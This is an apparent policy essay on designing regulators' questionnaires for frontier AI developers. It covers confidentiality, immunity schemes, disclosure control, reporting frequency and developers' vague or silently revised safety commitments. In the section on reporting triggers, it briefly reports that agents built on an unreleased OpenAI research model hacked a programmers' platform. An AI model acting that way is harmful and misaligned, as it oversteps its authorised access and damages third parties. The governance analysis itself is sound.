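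An earlier experiment by Singer comes closer to measuring candour because it tracked whether people answered individual sensitive questions. Few people refused any of them. On the questions that more than 3 per cent skipped, people promised absolute confidentiality skipped less often than two other groups, and in some cases the difference was statistically significant. The promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers. Singer also found signs that asking for a signature before the interview put people on their guard, and that asking afterwards produced better data. A regulator that wants signatures from the people who compiled and released the answers might therefore ask for them at the end of the form.

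Elaborate assurances can backfire. Mayer's review describes three experiments in which Singer, Hippler and Schwarz varied the confidentiality assurance on surveys about harmless subjects. People who read a more elaborate assurance were less willing to take part, apparently because they expected difficult or embarrassing questions. In a telephone survey by Frey, people who were reminded about confidentiality refused to answer income questions more often than people who heard no reminder. Reamer found that spoken guarantees may have made participants more apprehensive without improving their answers.

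It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI developers. Their lawyers already know that questions about weight security are sensitive, so a long pledge would not alarm them in the same way. The best evidence from companies suggests that pledges matter little. The large firms that Willimack and Nichols visited said that confidentiality was not why they withheld data. But most of that data was already public, so the firms had little to lose by disclosing it. The finding may not apply to a developer's list of its security weaknesses, which is not public.

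A promise also has to be believable. In a survey that Mayer cites, almost three-quarters of participants thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more cooperative. Of those who disagreed, 44 per cent thought it would fail because nobody could guarantee the interviewers would keep it. More educated people were more likely to have this doubt. A company's lawyers will presumably share it and look for exceptions to the promise.

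The safest approach is to write a short, accurate statement for each group of questions. One for the questions on weights might read:

*Only the regulator's security staff will read these answers. They will not publish them. They may share them with the national cybersecurity agency. The regulator may use them to open an investigation or impose a fine. It will store them on a computer with no internet connection and delete them after three years.*

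The sentence about fines may discourage candour, but a company that learned of this use only when it was fined would have good reason to distrust the rest of the pledge.

### Immunity for pilots

Regulators sometimes give up part of their power to punish in exchange for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975, after an airliner crashed in Virginia the previous December, killing 92 people. It wanted to hear about hazards and mistakes before they caused another accident.

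The FAA's safety reporting programme made no progress at first, and most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that pilots and others had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near-collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA then brought in NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The main organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members once the FAA had removed airline names and aircraft models from the database.

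From 1976, if somebody reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of crimes, accidents and serious misconduct. In 1979 the head of the FAA tried to abolish this immunity because he thought it prevented the agency from enforcing its rules. Pilots' organisations objected strongly, and he settled for a compromise.

According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA still removes anything that could identify the people in a report, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA does not ask for the reports or use them in enforcement. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

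- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

The FAA, the aviation organisations and the system's managers all judged the original waiver critical to getting reports. They may well have been right, but NASA's involvement and the organisations' support began at about the same time as the waiver, so the early history can't show whether immunity or a trusted recipient mattered more. Immunity also affects what people report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, so the number of reports partly reflects how many pilots feared punishment, not just how many incidents happened.

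A simple calculation shows why a waiver might work where a promise not to publish would fail. Suppose the developer whose former employee kept access faces a fine of $10 million for the lapse, and $15 million more if it conceals it. The regulator has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the lapse on its own. The expected cost of concealing it is

0.2 × ($10 million + $15 million) = $5 million,

while admitting it costs $10 million. A promise not to publish would spare the developer some embarrassment, but in fines alone it would still do better to keep quiet. If the regulator cut the fine for a prompt admission to $4 million, honesty would become the cheaper choice. It could get the same result by raising the chance of discovery above 40 per cent.

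The more a regulator reduces the penalty for lapses that a developer admits, the less reason the developer has to prevent them. The FAA complained about much the same problem in 1979. A partial reduction keeps some of that incentive. The regulator can also retain the full penalty for false answers and the power to order repairs.

Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to copy. Removing a pilot's name from a NASA report protects the pilot because many others could have written it, but only a few developers could have written a report about a new model's behaviour. Anonymity also prevents follow-up questions. In the late 1970s, NASA tried to remove identifying details within 72 hours. About 16 per cent of reports needed a follow-up call, and analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters, which left roughly one report in 20 with unanswered questions. That is acceptable when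 the aim is to find trends across many reports, but not when a regulator has to judge a dozen companies.

Aviation's immunity also excludes accidents, and three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A similar waiver would therefore be more useful for near misses. For example, California's incident rules do not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt.

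### When a total gives a company away

A regulator might try to keep individual answers secret and publish only totals. The U.S. Census Bureau has to do this carefully because *Title 13* forbids any publication from which a reader could identify a particular establishment's data, and leaving out the company's name is not always enough to prevent that.

Suppose three developers detected 70, 20 and 10 attempts to steal their weights, and the regulator publishes the total of 100. The second company can subtract its own 20 to learn that the other two detected 80 between them. If it guesses that the largest company detected all 80, its guess is only 10 too high, an error of about 14 per cent.

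Statistical offices use the *p-percent rule* to decide whether this is too close. They withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's value to within *p* per cent. For a total *T* with largest values *x*₁ and *x*₂, they withhold it when

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

Here the left side is 100 − 70 − 20 = 10. With *p* = 15 the right side is 10.5, so the regulator must withhold the total. With *p* = 10 the right side is 7, and the regulator could publish. The rule is based on what the second-largest company could work out, because that company can subtract the most from the total and so make the best estimate of the largest company's figure. The smallest company could only conclude that the other two had 90 attempts between them, 29 per cent more than the largest company's true figure. If only two companies contribute, each can work out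 the other's answer exactly, so the regulator must withhold the total for any value of *p*.

Withholding one total may not be enough either. If the regulator publishes 400 attempts for all developers and 300 for American ones, anyone can subtract to find the 100 for non-American developers. The regulator would have to withhold another figure as well.

Descriptions are even harder to anonymise. If California's annual report described the hack that OpenAI acknowledged in July, for example, readers could easily identify the company even if the report left out its name. The state may have to limit its report to little more than counts in years with few incidents.

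The same problem affects a proposal to pool developers' risk forecasts anonymously, which the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, discussed in March 2026. Anonymity would let a developer that expects its models to become dangerous soon say so without alarming its investors. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an account of the taskforce's July meeting, doesn't mention the idea.

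Suppose three developers put the chance that their next model will cross a particular danger threshold at 40, 5 and 2 per cent. The taskforce publishes the average, 15.7 per cent. The second developer multiplies this by three and subtracts its own 5 to get about 42, which is the sum of the other two forecasts and close to the largest one. Rounding the average to 16 hardly hides this, because the same calculation then gives 43.

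A larger pool would hide individual forecasts better. If one developer answers 40 per cent and eleven others answer 5 per cent, the average is about 8 per cent. One of the eleven could work out only that the others' forecasts add up to 90, which is more than twice the largest forecast, so the average passes the test easily. But the average also hides that one developer expects trouble, which might be what readers most want to know. The taskforce could publish how many forecasts fell into each broad band, so that readers would see one high forecast without a name. With only twelve companies, though, some readers would guess whose it was.

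Changes in membership can also reveal a forecast. If twelve developers average 10 per cent, and the average rises to 12 when a thirteenth joins, the newcomer's forecast must be

13 × 12 − 12 × 10 = 36 per cent,

provided that nobody else changed theirs. The taskforce could prevent this by publishing only for a fixed group, or by waiting until several companies had joined. It would also have to decide who collects the forecasts. If the AI Office does, the developers are anonymous only to the public, and an independent body like NASA might get franker answers.

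### Secrecy and public scrutiny

There are good reasons to keep answers confidential even if doing so does not make companies more candid. A list of the sites that hold a model's weights, with the number of people who can copy them, would help a thief. Sample questions from a biological weapons test might help someone trying to build such a weapon. Publication can also make answers less accurate, because companies like E would take even more care to match their earlier public statements.

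But secrecy also hides how well the regulator does its job. If the regulator accepted "fewer than 50 employees" from one developer and demanded an exact count from another, outsiders would not know to object. Reed and colleagues could show what was missing from three developers' test reports because the reports were public. Publication also lets employees notice false claims about their own company.

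Companies may also claim more secrecy than they need. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that the AI Act makes this too easy because a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence, while the regulator struggles to get access. Gauci, a practising lawyer, wants companies to have to justify such claims within 30 days. If they didn't, the regulator would automatically get access to the information in a secure setting.

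This criticism is partly right, because Article 78 sets no deadline or procedure for resolving disputes over secrecy. But the article mainly restricts what information authorities may request and what they do with it, and does not itself give a company the right to refuse. Gauci also cites a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a credit-scoring company could not refuse an explanation just by invoking trade secrets, and that an authority or a court had to weigh the competing interests. The case concerned an individual's rights under data protection law, but a developer would find it hard to argue that it owed a safety regulator less of an explanation.

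Gauci's most useful point is that showing information to a regulator is very different from publishing it. A trade secret may be a good reason not to publish an answer, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from an official who is legally bound to protect it.

### Different readers, different answers

The usual compromise is tiered access, in which some readers see more of the answers than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, recommended this to the Commerce Department in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). Official statistics already use tiered access. Anyone can read the published totals, but researchers must apply to use restricted data. They may use the data only for statistical purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*.

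A safety questionnaire could have three tiers:

| Who can read the answers | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Dates of tests, number of items and attempts, model version, whether outsiders took part |
| Approved researchers and partner agencies, in a secure room | Prompts, sample test items, full results with safeguards off |
| Named security staff at the regulator | Sites that hold the weights, number of people with access, weaknesses not yet repaired |

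The regulator should assign every item to a tier before it sends the form. If each developer chose its own redactions, the cautious ones would black out answers that others published, so readers could no longer compare developers. A developer could still ask to move an answer to a more restricted tier, but it would have to explain what harm publication would cause.

Tiers control who reads an answer but don't limit how those readers use it. A developer may trust five security officials to keep a secret and still worry that they will recommend a fine. The regulator could bar these officials from working on enforcement, but it would then have to decide what they should do if they discover a serious violation. The FAA's exceptions for crimes and accidents suggest that the officials could refer specified kinds of cases to enforcement staff, with developers told in advance which kinds.

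The most restricted tier would also put descriptions of every developer's weaknesses in one place, making the regulator a target for spies. The regulator could reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive records at the companies and sending staff to inspect them there.

Finally, the public would have to rely on people who can't reveal what they saw. Approved readers could publish a short statement saying which answer they had checked and whether they agreed with the developer's conclusion, much as STREAM asks of the independent bodies that see withheld details. The statement would be more credible if the regulator, not the developer, chose the readers.

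## What does answering cost, and how often should regulators ask?

A developer that trusts a regulator with its answers still has to pay people to find them. Statisticians call the time, cost and effort of answering *response burden*. *Measured burden* is the part a company can count, such as hours worked, wages and new software. *Perceived burden* is how heavy the work feels to the people doing it. An engineer may not mind spending three hours counting who can copy the model weights, but may resent spending twenty minutes on an answer nobody seems likely to read.

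Under the US Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies must estimate how long the questions will take to answer, invite public comment, and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Approval lasts up to three years, and the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks it. The estimate includes time spent reading instructions, searching records, building new systems and reviewing answers, but not work that respondents would have done anyway.

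The Act also creates an odd incentive. An agency can avoid the procedure by writing to nine developers instead of ten, or by asking each of them something different, which would ruin comparability. (This doesn't work for requirements in a general rule, which fall under the Act however few companies they affect.)

### The estimate of 5,000 hours

In the Federal Register proposal for quarterly reports, the Commerce Department put the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. If 15 companies reported, each would spend

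5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter.

That is roughly one person working for two weeks each quarter. The 333 hours is the lowest average that fits the department's total, because it is based on 15 companies, the department's highest estimate. If only five companies had exceeded the thresholds, the average would have been 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, mistook 333 hours for the department's maximum for one company.

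The department didn't show how it arrived at 5,000 hours. Its survey of January 2024 should have given it some idea, but it hadn't yet written the questions for the quarterly reports. The Chamber said each report would require joint work by the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support them. If these five groups split 83 hours evenly, each gets about 17. That might be enough to copy figures out of existing systems, but it leaves little time for lawyers to check every sentence and almost none to create records that don't exist. Companies would also have had to complete any unfinished answer within 14 days and reply to each request for clarification within seven.

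Missing records are probably the largest of these burdens. The large American companies that Willimack and Nichols visited judged burden more by whether the data were at hand than by the length of the form. A head of security might answer forty yes-or-no questions in an hour, but one question about how many training-code changes an AI wrote last quarter could take an engineer three weeks, more than the quarter's allowance, if nobody had labelled those changes.

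A heavy burden probably also makes answers less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Several respondents to the Dutch business survey admitted giving rough or knowingly wrong figures because the right ones took too long to work out. However, the researchers interviewed only a small number of people about their own behaviour, and did not test whether firms given a lighter form answered more accurately. Effort and error can also have the same cause. A figure that no system records is slow to find and easy to get wrong, so cutting other questions would do little to make it more accurate.

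The money is a minor issue for companies of this size. If the department's estimate were ten times too low, each company would need 3,330 hours a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $500,000, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold for large developers. The time of the few engineers who know the answers is scarcer, especially in the weeks before a release.

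A regulator can replace its estimate with real figures after one round. It could end the form by asking how many hours each kind of staff, including lawyers, spent on it and which item took the most work. Companies that want fewer questions have a reason to exaggerate the hours, but less reason to misreport the item.

### Annual, quarterly or within a week?

The department invited comments on its proposal until October 2024, and the frequency of reports was one of the main disputes. The Chamber wanted one report a year. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, wanted one or two. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer the department's questions. All three associations said the department had underestimated the hours, but none offered its own figure.

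They were probably right about the hours, but that doesn't mean reports should be annual, because much of the work comes before the first report. Suppose a company needs 400 hours to set up its records and 50 hours for each report after that. In the first year, one annual report would take 450 hours and four quarterly reports would take 600, only a third more. In each later year, annual reporting would take 50 hours and quarterly reporting 200, which is four times as much but still less than the department's original estimate.

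The associations' argument about the regulator's workload was stronger. CCIA doubted that the department could review so much information every quarter, and SIIA warned that the volume could make the answers less useful. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would produce 60 sets of answers a year. If officials don't read them, companies will learn that nobody notices a poor answer, as the Slovenian businesses did.

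Safety organisations thought quarterly reports would miss too much. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) asked for a full account of each company's safety and security measures in the first report, then quarterly updates. It also asked that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wanted notice within about a week if a company unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. Otherwise, a company could start a risky training run just after filing its report. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended unscheduled reports to catch sudden breakthroughs.

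The two sides were closer on the schedule than they appeared. MIRI called quarterly reports generally appropriate, but called only schedules less frequent than every six months insufficient. CCIA and SIIA would both have accepted reports every six months.

Annual reports would also fit poorly with the department's six-month planning horizon, because companies could plan and finish a run in the second half of the year before the department heard of it. With quarterly notifications, each quarter appears in two successive forecasts, so the department can also see which plans changed.

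For unplanned runs, the delay depends on how often companies notify the department. If a company decides to start a run the day after a quarterly notification, the department learns of it about three months later and gets detailed answers a month after that. With CCIA's 60 days to reply, detailed answers take about eight months if notifications are six-monthly and about 14 months if they are annual.

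These delays look long given the pace of AI development in 2026. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February until it announced the model on 7 April. That whole period falls between the quarterly deadlines of 15 January and 15 April that the Commerce proposal would have set. Unless Anthropic had mentioned its plans in January, the department would first have heard of the model from the public announcement, even if the quarterly form had been twice as long.

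Release dates are also a poor trigger for reports. New York's law will require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making it available to somebody else. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) says that most of the OpenAI agents that hacked a platform for programmers in July ran on an internal research model the company had not released. A questionnaire limited to released models would not have covered those agents.

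A regulator should therefore ask for notice of some events as they happen, but it has to define them carefully. Asking for notice of "unforeseen" capabilities would work poorly, because a company that expected almost anything would never have to report. Events with dates that a company can look up work better. For example, a developer could send notice within a week of the first time staff outside a model's training team used it, or the first time a test score exceeded a limit the company had set in advance.

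Regulators still need regular reports, because when a company sends no event reports, they can't tell whether it had no events or failed to notice them. Annual reports, which the industry associations prefer, make sense for matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a training run. But the number of people with access to the weights can change in a week, and a company with good records can look it up in minutes, so regulators have little reason to wait a year for it.

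### A short core, rotating modules and prefilled answers

One way to combine these schedules is to ask a few questions every quarter and take turns with the rest.

| Part of the form | When companies answer | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| Core, 12 items | Every quarter, on fixed dates | People and AI agents with access to the weights, models in internal use, planned training runs, detected thefts |
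| Four modules, 20 items each | One module each quarter | Staff vetting, monitoring of AI agents, outside testing, emergency shutdown |
| Event notice, 4 items | Within a week of the event | What happened, when, which model, and whom to call |

Asking all 92 core and module items every quarter would require 368 answers a year. Asking the core plus one module each quarter would require 32 answers a quarter, or 128 a year. The saving in hours may be proportionally smaller or larger, depending on which items need new records. Every company should get the same module in the same quarter so that their answers cover the same period.

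The regulator can publish all four modules in January, so that companies know which records to keep, and then draw lots during the year to decide which module to send next. The random order makes it harder for companies to tidy up one area just before the questions arrive. But if a module is drawn first one year and last the next, 21 months would pass between its two rounds of questions. A change in staff vetting could go unreported for that long, so companies need to file a separate event notice for any serious change in a module's subject.

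*Prefilling* means sending the form with last quarter's answers already on it. It saves the most time on facts that rarely change, such as the addresses of data centres or the amount of computation used to train a finished model. The Commerce proposal would have had a similar effect by letting companies report only what had changed, or confirm that nothing had. CCIA wanted it to be clear that this option covered models and computing clusters that a company had already reported and was still running.

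Prefilling is riskier for counts. Developer E, which reported 49 people with access to its weights when the true number was 60, would find 49 already in the box and could confirm it every quarter. The regulator might mistake the unchanged figure for a stable security practice. For counts, it would be better to leave the box empty, show the old figure only after the company has entered a new one, and ask about any large difference. E's lawyer could still copy the number from her own copy of the last form, but the regulator can also ask when somebody last checked the record.

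*Fixed calendar dates* help companies plan and add no burden. The Commerce proposal set them for notifications but not for the detailed answers, which were due 30 days after the questions arrived, so a company couldn't know in advance when it would need its engineers. The regulator could send the core questions on the same day each quarter and keep variable deadlines for follow-ups.

### One form for California, New York and Brussels

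A developer that operates in several places may have to describe the same facts several times. SIIA raised this problem in 2024 and asked the Commerce Department to align its questions with the code of practice the EU was drafting.

By late 2026, the greatest progress came from New York copying California. Governor Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the amended act with California's SB 53. New York now has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and nearly the same requirements for safety frameworks and public reports on new models. The text published by the New York State Senate also requires the same four facts about a critical safety incident as California's reporting form.

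The remaining differences mostly concern timing and the regulator's powers.

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the regulator agrees to |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years, or sooner if the details change |
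| Power to add reporting requirements by regulation | No comparable power | Yes |

New York can refuse a developer's schedule for internal-use summaries, so it could put every company on the same calendar quarters and make their summaries easier to compare. Cooley treats New York's and California's rules on these summaries as matching, but they differ on this point. If New York does set a common schedule, developers will probably send California the same summaries on the same dates to avoid the extra work of a second schedule.

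One incident form could also serve both states if developers met the shorter deadline. An answer written within 72 hours will often be incomplete, but New York lets developers amend it later. A good shared form would start with the four basic facts and leave questions about causes and repairs for a second part, due perhaps a month later.

The states have not yet created such a form. On 10 November, New York opened a portal for developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), while California receives reports through a separate one. A report to one state does not satisfy the other's law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that developers could meet either state's incident-reporting requirement by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if that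 state's regulator designates one, and that Illinois extends this option to safety frameworks and audits. But Congress has not passed a law that would supply the standard.

Narayan proposed in September 2026 that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets New York's office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Sharing them could reduce duplicate questions, but only if the other states agreed to rely on New York's copy. Companies would also need to know from the start who might read their answers.

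The duplication may not yet be much of a burden. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that, because California and New York had aligned their laws, developers were not facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of a single federal law had predicted. The burden could grow if New York uses its power to add questions and other states write different ones.

There has been less alignment with the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws share core priorities with international approaches, but there is still no common form. The AI Office chooses its questions and deadlines in each request, and the clauses in the state laws recognise only federal standards, so an answer sent to the AI Office doesn't count in California or New York.

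Regulators could agree on a shared form without changing their laws. It would have a common core with identical definitions and reference dates, and a separate annex for each jurisdiction, so that the EU could ask about copyright and New York about ownership. A developer would compile the core once and send it to every regulator. The main drawback is that correcting a badly worded core question would require every regulator to agree. Keeping the core short and trying new questions in one jurisdiction's annex first could limit this problem.

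## Why do companies answer vaguely when the law requires an answer?

A developer may know the exact number and still prefer to write "fewer than 50 employees". Such strategic vagueness helps the developer when a precise answer would hurt it. A law that requires an answer does little to prevent this, because a vague answer also complies. Economists have modelled when people reveal private information, and their models help to show which remedies could work.

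### Why silence should not work

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose each developer knows its own safety score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers may keep their scores secret but can't lie about them, and each wants the regulator to believe its score is as high as possible.

If nobody discloses, the regulator's best guess about every developer is the average, 50. Developers above 50 then gain by disclosing. Once they do, the remaining developers have scores between 0 and 50, and the best guess about them falls to 25. Developers above 25 now disclose, the guess falls to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose. Economists call this *unravelling*.

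It depends on disclosure being free. Suppose that disclosing costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because competitors learn something useful. If everyone below a score of *t* stays silent, the regulator reads silence as *t*/2. The developer at *t* will disclose only if

*t* − 20 > *t*/2,

which means *t* > 40. Developers above 40 disclose and the rest stay silent. The regulator correctly guesses that the silent ones average 20, but it can't tell a developer at 5 from one at 39. The developer at 39 has no reason to help, since disclosing would leave it with 19 points instead of 20.

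The cut-off is always twice the cost. If the cost fell to 5 points, only developers below 10 would stay silent, and if it rose to 50, nobody would disclose.

Silence can also last because some companies have nothing to disclose, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free, but one developer in four has never measured its score and can't prove this. If developers that know they score below 33 stay silent, the regulator can't tell them apart from those that don't know their scores. Half of the silent developers are then ones that never measured, whose scores average 50, and half are low scorers, who average about 17. The regulator's best guess for a silent developer is therefore about 33, so a developer that scores below that gains nothing by disclosing its score.

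A legal duty to answer has a limited effect if the regulator accepts vague answers. The law can forbid blank fields, but a company that writes "we maintain robust controls" discloses as little as one that leaves the field blank, and it has the same incentive to withhold information.

### Claims that nobody can check

Developers in these models can't lie. In practice, though, any developer can write "our monitoring is strong", because nobody can prove it false. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such claims can carry when the person making them and the person reading them want different things.

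Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer wants the regulator to believe its score is 0.1 higher than it really is. The regulator then can't trust exact claims, because if it believed a developer that claimed 0.5, developers at 0.4 would claim 0.5 too.

A system of two rough messages can still be stable, however. Suppose developers below 0.3 say "low" and the others say "high". The regulator reads "low" as 0.15 and "high" as 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both. Developers below 0.3 do better with "low" and those above do better with "high", so no developer has a reason to switch messages.

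A third message would not be credible. With a bias of *b*, the regulator can believe *n* different messages only if

2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three. Halving the bias to 0.05 would allow three messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more would leave the regulator with no information.

A conflict of interest can therefore keep answers vague even if nobody is lazy or confused. If the regulator can't check any of the answer, it will learn no more from fifty pages on monitoring than from "high" or "low". The regulator has to reduce the conflict or ask for something it could check, such as the number of people who had access on 30 June.

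### What people do with silence

Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players usually reported high numbers and withheld low ones, so silence was a clear sign of a low number. But many of those guessing still guessed too high when the first player said nothing, unless they received repeated feedback.

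In a second experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, the same researchers required players to report, as a mandatory questionnaire requires companies to. The reports had to be true, but players could choose how complicated to make them, for example by giving a string of numbers for the other player to add up. They chose complicated reports more than half the time. This benefited them because the players reading the reports made systematic mistakes.

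In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let players report a range that contained the true number, so a player with a 2 could truthfully report "between 2 and 5". Players used ranges that started at the true number and went up, and some of their readers guessed too high.

The players were volunteers competing for small sums, and officials who question companies for a living may be harder to fool. But those officials will also need feedback, because if they never learn the facts behind a vague answer, they can't tell that they interpreted it too favorably.

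### Longer reports, less information

Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Many of these descriptions are *boilerplate*, standard text that would be equally true of almost any company.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examines US annual reports from 1996 to 2013. Their median length grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, with more boilerplate and repetition and less specific detail. When software sorted the text into 150 topics, risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets accounted for almost all the growth. New requirements explained most of that growth. This is what one would expect if companies meet a duty to describe risks by adding statements that nobody can hold against them.

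Specific answers seem to be useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) counted the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in each company's risk section and divided by the section's length. When this share was higher, share prices reacted more strongly to the report and analysts assessed the company's risk better. Companies that choose to be specific may differ in other ways, so the detail may not fully explain these results.

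### "May", "aim to" and "as appropriate"

The nearest thing to risk factors in AI is the *safety framework*, a document in which a developer sets out how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent.

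The graders gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They found this discretionary wording around the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

Some companies also weakened their wording. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but by August xAI said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had named the councils that reviewed its safety decisions, but later replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

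These grades are for documents, so a careful company that writes little will do badly. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry. SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. Rankings also depend on how heavily the grader penalises vague wording. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but two indexes that also count evidence such as research and model reports rank Google DeepMind higher.

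California's SB 53 gives companies a new reason to write vaguely. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the law does not specify which standards a company's safety framework must contain, but it requires the company to follow the framework it writes. A company that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises an outside test within 30 days, it breaks the law when the test takes 31, so it is safer to write that it "may seek outside testing as appropriate", a commitment that is almost impossible to break.

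Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead under SB 53, because their reports are a written record regulators can use if a claim later proves false. This is a good argument about lies, but it doesn't apply well to vagueness, because a sufficiently vague statement can't be proven false.

### Changes that companies do not mention

SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether readers can learn what changed from companies' own explanations. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and compared each material change with the accompanying changelog or announcement.

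For eight of the revisions, the company had published some explanation. A reader of these explanations could not have identified 64 per cent of the 392 material changes. About half of those belonged to a group of commitments that the company did mention, for example by saying that it had changed its procedures. The explanations did not point even that roughly to the remaining 30 per cent of all changes. (The other four revisions were xAI's, and came with no explanation.)

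Leaving aside new commitments, 75 per cent of the changes across all twelve revisions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. In their explanations, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one danger threshold at the point where AI research became substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. It then removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

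The length of an explanation made little difference, as Crawford and Sobel's model would suggest. Listing more changes separately seemed to leave fewer unidentified. OpenAI listed twelve items for 42 changes and left 57 per cent unidentified, while Microsoft listed six for 21 changes and left 86 per cent. But eight revisions are too few to be confident about this.

AI models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 per cent figure is less certain than the 30 per cent figure. Other models that coded a sample found about the same proportion of weakened commitments.

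These revisions are also the closest thing to a public test of what companies file under SB 53, because the summaries of internal use are confidential. Companies left 60 per cent of changes unidentified in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that requiring a justification made things better, and a company can explain at length why it changed its framework without saying what it changed.

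### What companies disclose when somebody asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company disclosed the computing power used in training. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and compiled the information themselves for six of them. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

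The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall in 2025 may come from harder questions and different respondents, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators that year and added companies. But part of it came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The earlier rise is more encouraging for anyone designing a questionnaire. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report. The companies then published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Apparently nobody had asked them directly for this information before.

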